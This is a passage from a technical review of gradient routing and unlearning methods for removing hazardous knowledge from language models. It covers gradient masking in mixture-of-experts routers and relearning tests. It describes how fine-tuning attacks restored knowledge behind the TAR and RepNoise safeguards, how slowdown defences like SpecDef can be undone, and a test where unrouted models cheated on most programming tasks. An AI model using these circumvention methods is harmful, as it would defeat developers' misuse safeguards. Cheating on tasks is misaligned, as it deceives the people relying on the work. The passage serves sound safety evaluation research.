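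Routing could still have side effects on robustness. Deleting neurons can damage a model's general ability, which might narrow the margin between correct and incorrect answers and make the correct ones easier for an attack to change. The penalty on large internal values in the digit experiment might make a network less sensitive to its input, or the decoder might compensate with larger weights. We would need experiments to determine which effects matter.

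Two routing papers use the word "robust" in senses that don't involve altered inputs, which can cause confusion with adversarial robustness. Cloud and colleagues aim for "robust unlearning", meaning that the model lacks the internal mechanisms for a task and does not merely perform badly at it. Shilov and colleagues call SGTM robust to label errors and to adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone retrains the model to recover the deleted knowledge.

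Removal could nevertheless limit the harm from a successful attack on a language model. If a jailbreak gets a model to answer a question about virology, the answer can only be as good as the model's remaining knowledge. But the jailbreak would still have worked, and would probably work equally well on a subject the developer had not removed.

Ward and colleagues came closest to a test with hostile inputs when they instructed models to cheat on programming tasks. They read their GRAFT model's attempts by hand and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly. A model with the same adapters but no routing cheated on roughly 80% of the tasks, so routing was responsible. They also cautioned that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is failing to follow its user, so the result is evidence of a changed tendency but not necessarily of a better product.

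This experiment provides little evidence about adversarial robustness. Zero cases in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even for the instruction the researchers used. More importantly, they kept that instruction fixed and did not search for wording that would defeat the model. Nasr and colleagues' re-evaluation of language-model defences showed that tests with fixed prompts can be badly misleading.

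### Expert selection in the forward pass

Routing in mixture-of-experts models, which is a different technique from gradient routing, can cause gradient masking in the original sense. A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each input. In a sparse model, only the one or two highest-scoring experts process the input, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation. This routing happens in the forward pass, every time the model runs.

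The names are easy to confuse. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) train a forward-pass router to send examples with similar gradients to the same expert. They call this "gradient-aligned routing", but it does not confine chosen data to a removable part of the model. GRAM's modules look like experts, but Roland and colleagues state that it has no learned router and does not choose modules token by token.

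Hard selection can make the model's output jump. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.53, an attacker can change it by up to 0.031, and the router sends values below 0.55 to expert A and the rest to expert B. Expert A gives the correct label a lead of $2 + 10(x - 0.53)$, while expert B always scores a wrong label highest. The gradient at 0.53 comes from expert A alone, so an attacker who follows it to reduce the lead will lower the pixel. At the lowest allowed value, 0.499, the lead is still 1.69. Raising the pixel to 0.55 would switch the input to expert B and cause an error. Many designs multiply the chosen expert's output by its router score. This gives the router some gradient, but the gradient still contains no information about expert B's output.

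How much this matters depends on how far the experts disagree. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analysed a smooth version in which the output is a weighted average of all the experts. For two experts with equal weights, the router adds at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\big\|(f_1(x) - f_2(x))\,(s_1 - s_2)\big\|$$

to the model's sensitivity, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the experts' outputs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the router's weights for them. If the experts agree, this term is zero. With hard selection, likewise, switching between experts that agree would not change the output.

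Experiments by Puigcerver and colleagues suggested that experts often give similar outputs for inputs near the border between them. They compared a standard image classifier with a version that had 32 experts in every second MLP layer and used two of them for each image patch. On ImageNet, the version with experts made fewer errors under 40-step PGD over a wide range of perturbation limits. They inferred that the experts agreed because accuracy held up even though the attacks often changed which experts the router chose. In one early layer, up to about 20% of these choices changed under PGD and up to about 50% under APGD.

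But PGD and APGD both follow gradients, so these results can't rule out masking. A gradient-free attack, or one designed for the router, would have been a better test. The model with experts was also slightly more accurate on clean images, with an error rate of 17.8% against 19.3%. A larger model without experts did about as well under attack but used more compute.

The results in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) show clearer signs of masking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training, using four experts and sending each image to one of them. Such a model should have almost no robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255, yet it was still 52.54% accurate under a 50-step PGD attack on the whole model.

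They then held the router's choice fixed while computing the perturbation, so that PGD attacked only the experts. The complete model's accuracy on the resulting images fell to 3.11%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 14.25% when the attack targeted the whole model and 2.95% when it targeted only the experts. An attacker with full access can ignore the router, so the model's true accuracy under attack is at most 2.95%. Ordinary PGD had overstated it by about 50 percentage points.

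Zhang and colleagues concluded that the experts are more vulnerable than the router. They also warned that selecting a single expert is not differentiable and can make standard attacks fail, though they did not call this gradient masking. It meets the definition used here, because adversarial examples existed for nearly every image but attacks that followed the whole model's gradient missed about half of them.

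The hard choice may not be the whole explanation, because PGD still left 46.02% accuracy when gradients were computed through a smooth average of all the experts. Perhaps an attack on the whole model keeps pushing the image from one expert to another and loses the progress it made against the first. The effect also varied between models. One with a different kind of expert was tested on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, with a limit of 2/255. PGD left 34.53% accuracy when it attacked the whole model and 29.21% when it attacked the experts. AutoAttack on the whole model was the strongest attack there, leaving 14.24%.

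Their proposed defences also looked better under PGD than under stronger attacks. One, RT-ER, adds a term to adversarial training that keeps the router's second choice of expert stable under attack, in case an attacker switches to it. The others average a standard model with an RT-ER model, giving the RT-ER model 70% of the weight. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy.

| Model | PGD on the whole model | AutoAttack on the whole model | Lowest accuracy reported |
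|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 52.54% | 14.25% | 2.95% |
| RT-ER | 69.09% | 54.36% | 54.36% |
| Average, models trained separately | 67.81% | 33.64% | 14.34% |
| Average, models trained jointly | 74.62% | 54.55% | 45.55% |

Attacking the standard model alone produced the lowest accuracy for both averages. Under PGD, the separately trained average would have ranked almost level with RT-ER, although its accuracy under the best attack was 40 points lower.

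Video classifiers show a similar gap even after adversarial training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, attacked a four-expert model that labels human actions in short clips. With perturbations limited to 8/255, PGD on the whole model reduced accuracy to 22.09%. Their joint attack, which also steers the clip towards the router's lowest-ranked expert, reduced it to 4.95%.

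The router term accounts for about 10 of the 17 points. The joint attack also adjusts its step size for each frame and rewards perturbations that change the output sharply, and with these two improvements but no router term, accuracy was 15.05%. In a wider comparison on a model trained the same way, AutoAttack did not reveal the weakness, leaving 21.43% accuracy where the joint attack left 6.15%. These results fit the account of hard selection above, in which the whole model's gradient gives little information about how to reach a weaker expert. But Wang and colleagues did not test for masking directly, and a better loss can strengthen an attack even when the gradients are sound.

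They also trained a model against their own router and expert attacks, and it kept 36.37% accuracy under PGD and 33.96% under the joint attack. The small gap is encouraging, but the training and test attacks came from the same family, so an independent attack would be more informative.

Expert selection does not always create false robustness. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) added expert layers to CIFAR-100 classifiers. Robustness to PGD and APGD improved only modestly without adversarial training, but more with it. In some models, the router sent most images to a few experts, which therefore received most of the adversarial training. Some of these experts were more robust alone than the complete model. A single fixed expert involves no switching, so hard selection cannot explain its measured robustness. However, both attacks followed gradients, so other causes of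 masking remain possible.

Hard selection also makes these models harder to train, and the remedies could help attackers. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes one, DenseMixer, which keeps the hard choice in the forward pass but uses a straight-through approximation in the backward pass. Its gradient for the router includes the outputs of all the experts, even those the router did not choose. The attacker in the one-pixel example would learn from this gradient that expert B gives a wrong answer. DenseMixer requires every expert to process the input, however.

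GRAM avoids the problem as long as its modules stay fixed for each deployment, because a small change to the input cannot switch a module on or off. If a provider used a classifier to choose modules for each request, the system would have a hard selection step again. A gradient-based attack could then miss the wording that switches on the virology module, and a tester would need to attack the classifier as well as the model.

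## Testing whether routed knowledge has been removed

Deleting the forget parameters raises the loss on the forget data, but a high loss does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The remaining weights may still hold it in a form that no longer reaches the output, and a small repair could then bring it back.

Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct word in a virology text, so its loss on that word is 0.69. Subtracting 10 from the word's logit lowers the probability to about 0.00005 and raises the loss to 10, but adding the 10 back restores the original model. A tester who concluded from the high loss that the knowledge was gone would make the same mistake as one who concluded from a failed attack that a distilled network was robust. The distilled network's weakness reappeared when Carlini and Wagner divided its logits by a constant.

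### Controls on the loss

Shilov and colleagues guarded against this by calibrating each model's logits before measuring its loss. They trained one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which the model adds to that token's logit in every context. The training objective was

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}},$$

where the two terms are the losses on forget and retain data. The large weight on the retain loss prevents the calibration from improving the forget loss at the expense of general performance. In the example above, calibration would largely restore the missing 10. Filtered models received the same treatment, so the comparison with SGTM was fair. But a fixed number per token can correct only an error that is the same in every context, so calibration cannot expose knowledge that is suppressed deeper in the network.

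A few extreme values can also raise an average loss. An average of 4 could mean that every token has a loss of 4, or that 90% of tokens have a loss of 3 and 10% have a loss of 13. In the second case, the model would still predict most of the text fairly well. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the loss of each token in the biology test articles. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, and it had no long tail of extreme losses.

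Roland and colleagues instead looked at individual sentences, shading each token by how much its loss exceeded an ordinary model's. They found that switching off a GRAM module mainly affected a few technical terms. This is compatible with the broader shift under SGTM, because common words should remain easy to predict even in a sentence about viruses. They set the colour scale using a model trained on filtered data, which is a better reference than any general rule about how widely the loss should spread. However, they chose the sentences as illustrations, so these examples do not show how common the pattern is.

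### How a relearning test works

A relearning test checks for suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning the model on the removed subject. If the weights still hold most of the knowledge, a little training should restore it, whereas a model that never had it should take longer to learn it. Any model will learn the subject eventually, so testers need to compare the result with another model, most usefully one trained on data with the subject filtered out.

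Some testers fix the amount of training and measure how far the loss falls, while others fix a target loss and count the tokens needed to reach it. Both results depend on several choices:

- **Budget.** A small amount of training reveals only knowledge that is very easy to restore. With a very large amount, every model recovers and the differences between them disappear.
- **Data.** Text on the removed subject can restore old knowledge, but it also teaches the subject again. Text on unrelated subjects can only restore what is already there.
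- **Optimiser settings.** If the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is too low, the model hardly changes. If it is too high, training can damage the model. Either mistake makes removal look more durable than it is.

The learning rate alone can determine whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge that seemed to have been removed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had undergone various kinds of unlearning (removing knowledge from a finished model) and measured their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. For an unlearning method called TAR, accuracy rose only from 29% to 31% in 510 steps at the lowest learning rate they tried, but reached 62% in about 66 steps at the highest.

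A relearning test therefore gives only an upper bound on the cost of recovery:

$$\text{tokens needed with the best fine-tuning} \;\le\; \text{tokens needed with the fine-tuning used}.$$

As with robust accuracy, a better attack can only lower the figure.

### Retraining on a few examples

Cloud and colleagues retrained their children's-story model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forget stories. They compared the model with one trained on filtered data and one treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes a trained model to corrupt its internal representations of forget data while keeping those of other data the same.

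When every forget story had a label, RMU produced the highest loss before retraining, but retraining undid most of the effect. The filtered model resisted retraining best. The routed model ended with a higher loss than the RMU model, but routing had also made it worse in general. When Cloud and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each model's loss with its own loss before removal, routing only matched RMU. Applying RMU to the routed model removed the knowledge more durably than either method alone.

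When some labels were missing, routing outperformed both RMU and filtering, before and after retraining, although performance on retain stories declined more as the team routed more data. In this experiment, the case for routing therefore depends on incomplete labels.

In their virology test, the team trained the 700-million-parameter model for 32 steps on general web text to repair the damage from deletion. They then trained it for 20 steps on two virology documents and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other virology documents.

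| Test text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The final loss was 0.182 higher than before deletion on virology text and 0.032 higher on general text. The model therefore typically gave the correct token about 17% less probability than before on virology text and about 3% less on general text. When the team left out the 20 tokens they had routed, the virology loss was still 0.171 higher, so the model had not merely learned to avoid those tokens.

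However, about nine-tenths of the initial rise in virology loss disappeared, so most of the rise must have come from general damage or from losing knowledge that was easily restored. The remaining gap is good evidence that the removal was partly selective, but two documents are very little data. The comparison is also with the same model before deletion, so it does not show how a model that had never seen virology text would have performed.

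### Relearning biology after SGTM

Shilov and colleagues did much more fine-tuning in their Wikipedia experiment. They fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything. The weak filter had removed only biology articles, while the strict filter had also removed articles on neighbouring subjects.

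| Method of removal | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. Recovery therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text after SGTM, and about a tenth as much after RMU. This is the strongest evidence that routing does more than suppress knowledge.

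The comparison with RMU is less informative about unlearning in general. Shilov and colleagues used one version of RMU, which changed the MLP weights in only 3 of the model's 16 layers, so most of the model's biology knowledge was probably still in the other layers. The difference between SGTM and weak filtering is also small. All the reported step counts are multiples of 25, so 325 and 350 may be neighbouring measurements.

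SGTM was slightly worse than the filtered models on general text, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly, which would give SGTM an unfair advantage in this test. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues used earlier saved versions of the filtered models, whose general loss was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher. They took the weak-filter model after 8,500 of its 9,689 training steps and the strict-filter model after 8,000, then fine-tuned both in the same way.

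SGTM reached the target in about as many steps as the undertrained weak-filter model. Its biology loss also stayed above that of the undertrained strict-filter model for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore does not explain most of SGTM's resistance. However, the control is stronger evidence that SGTM matches weak filtering than that it matches strict filtering.

SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak-filter model's at first, and then the two curves converged. From this, Shilov and colleagues inferred that SGTM had erased some biology knowledge only superficially, but that much of the rest was hard to recover.

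### Relearning after GRAM

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on forget data. In the experiment on children's stories, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 samples from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary one.

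| Method | General stories | Removed topics before fine-tuning | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning raised the scores of GRAM and filtering by the same amount, but it returned the MaxEnt model almost to the level of an ordinary one. A tester also needs a general score. DEMix, which has no large shared core, had the strongest removal score in the table, 0.30, but it did almost as badly on everything else.

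Another result from these stories suggests that restricting the gradients made the removal last. With the modules switched off, the score on removed topics after fine-tuning was 0.78 when the core had never learned from the sensitive topics (an auxiliary spread of 0) and 0.97 when it had always learned from them.

The 800-million-parameter model, trained on real dual-use subjects, was fine-tuned on 512 passages per subject. That is about 0.5 million tokens, or roughly 1.3% of the text on each subject in the training data. Roland and colleagues made up to 200 passes over the passages and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate test text. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

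Both GRAM and filtering appeared more resistant in larger models, but the test also became easier to pass. The budget stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew with the model, so it fell from the equivalent of about a fifth of the original text on each subject for the 50-million-parameter model to about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter one. Roland and colleagues acknowledged that this explains part of the trend. The comparison between methods at each size is not affected, since they all had the same budget.

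### Safeguards that disrupt fine-tuning

Fine-tuning follows parameter gradients, so a safeguard could pass a relearning test just by making those gradients hard to use. The knowledge would still be in the weights, much as adversarial examples still exist for a model with masked input gradients.

A model with two weights shows how rescaling can make fine-tuning seem to fail. The model computes $p = uvx$ with $u = v = 1$, and its loss is $(p - y)^2$. Replacing $u$ with 100 and $v$ with 0.01 leaves every output unchanged. But the curvature of the loss with respect to $v$ is $2u^2x^2$, which at $x = 1$ rises from 2 to 20,000. Gradient descent on $v$ becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the largest usable step falls from 1 to 0.0001. If the rest of the network must use the same step size, its weights hardly move and fine-tuning seems to fail. Setting $u$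 and $v$ back to 1 fixes the problem. An optimiser that chose a separate step size for each weight could avoid it in this simple case.

Rosati and colleagues built a safeguard called SpecDef on this principle. It enlarges selected components of a network's weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. They showed that it slows both ordinary optimisers and some that take curvature into account. They also considered making the gradients noisy, but rejected this because Athalye and colleagues had shown that such defences are easy to defeat.

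SpecDef has a similar weakness. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training, though this requires a linear increase in the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of safeguards that work by slowing training. They concluded that such methods can help prevent accidental misuse, but stopping a determined attacker will require a different approach.

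Other safeguards may have unintentionally depended on poor gradients. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which first scrambles a model's representations of dangerous subjects and then trains the model to resist fine-tuning. The paper presented TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous set of attacks it considered. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), along with a similar claim about RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes a model's representations of harmful questions towards random noise.

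Small changes to the tests could reverse the results. RepNoise's original evaluation used a fixed order for the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and repeated each attack five times, some runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR also failed in some repetitions of attacks that it had reportedly resisted. Using a standard training program or slightly different settings made the attacks succeed more consistently.

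Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks on TAR had failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspected that these early updates damaged the model, so they designed a version of the attack with a steadier start. The loss then fell smoothly, and most of the removed knowledge returned. This is the closest known parallel to gradient masking in this field, since TAR's apparent durability seems to have depended partly on a failure of the attack's optimiser.

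Their most direct evidence of suppression came from fine-tuning both models on data that did not contain the removed knowledge. The models largely recovered the abilities that the safeguards were supposed to have removed, which this training could not have restored if the information had been gone.

Qi and colleagues also criticised the summary of the TAR results. The main figure was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same fine-tuning approach and dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one attack to succeed, so the worst result matters more than the average.

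### Checks missing from the routing studies

Gradient routing is not designed to make fine-tuning difficult, so it is less likely to make a relearning test misleading in this way. Deletion can still damage the network and make its first fine-tuning updates unstable. The SGTM results are some evidence against such instability, because SGTM's biology loss fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, whereas TAR's rose sharply.

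The routing papers report no attacks designed specifically for a routed model. Cloud and colleagues varied the number of retraining stories, and the other two teams each describe a fixed fine-tuning procedure. An adaptive test might add a new, untrained module where the old one was, in case the remaining weights can still use it. It would also search for the best optimiser settings for each model separately, including the filtered ones, since a single procedure may suit one model better than another.

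Fine-tuning on unrelated text would be another useful check. Cloud and colleagues did something similar when they briefly trained their model on retain stories to repair it, and the loss on forget stories stayed high afterwards. But Qi and colleagues' results suggest that ruling out suppression requires a longer test.

Testing with a larger budget matters most for GRAM. Roland and colleagues said their budget represented a limited adversary, and they expected that much more data would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. It is unclear whether GRAM would still match filtering at that point, because its core learned from some of the text on sensitive subjects and may hold traces that a filtered model lacks. SGTM's test continued until the models fully recovered the knowledge, but those models had only 254 million parameters.

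These relearning results all measure loss, which does not directly show whether a model can answer a dangerous question. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. Researchers should run such tests on larger routed models, though the scores can also be misleading. An early version of TAR scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when testers compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, the same model scored above 45%.

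A user can also give a model missing information without fine-tuning, for example by pasting a virology paper into the prompt. Filtered models are known to be vulnerable to this. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable too, but did not test it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test for models with public weights, because people who run these models can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. Even completely removing the knowledge would not prevent a model from using a document in its prompt, since that depends on the general reading and reasoning ability that developers want to keep.
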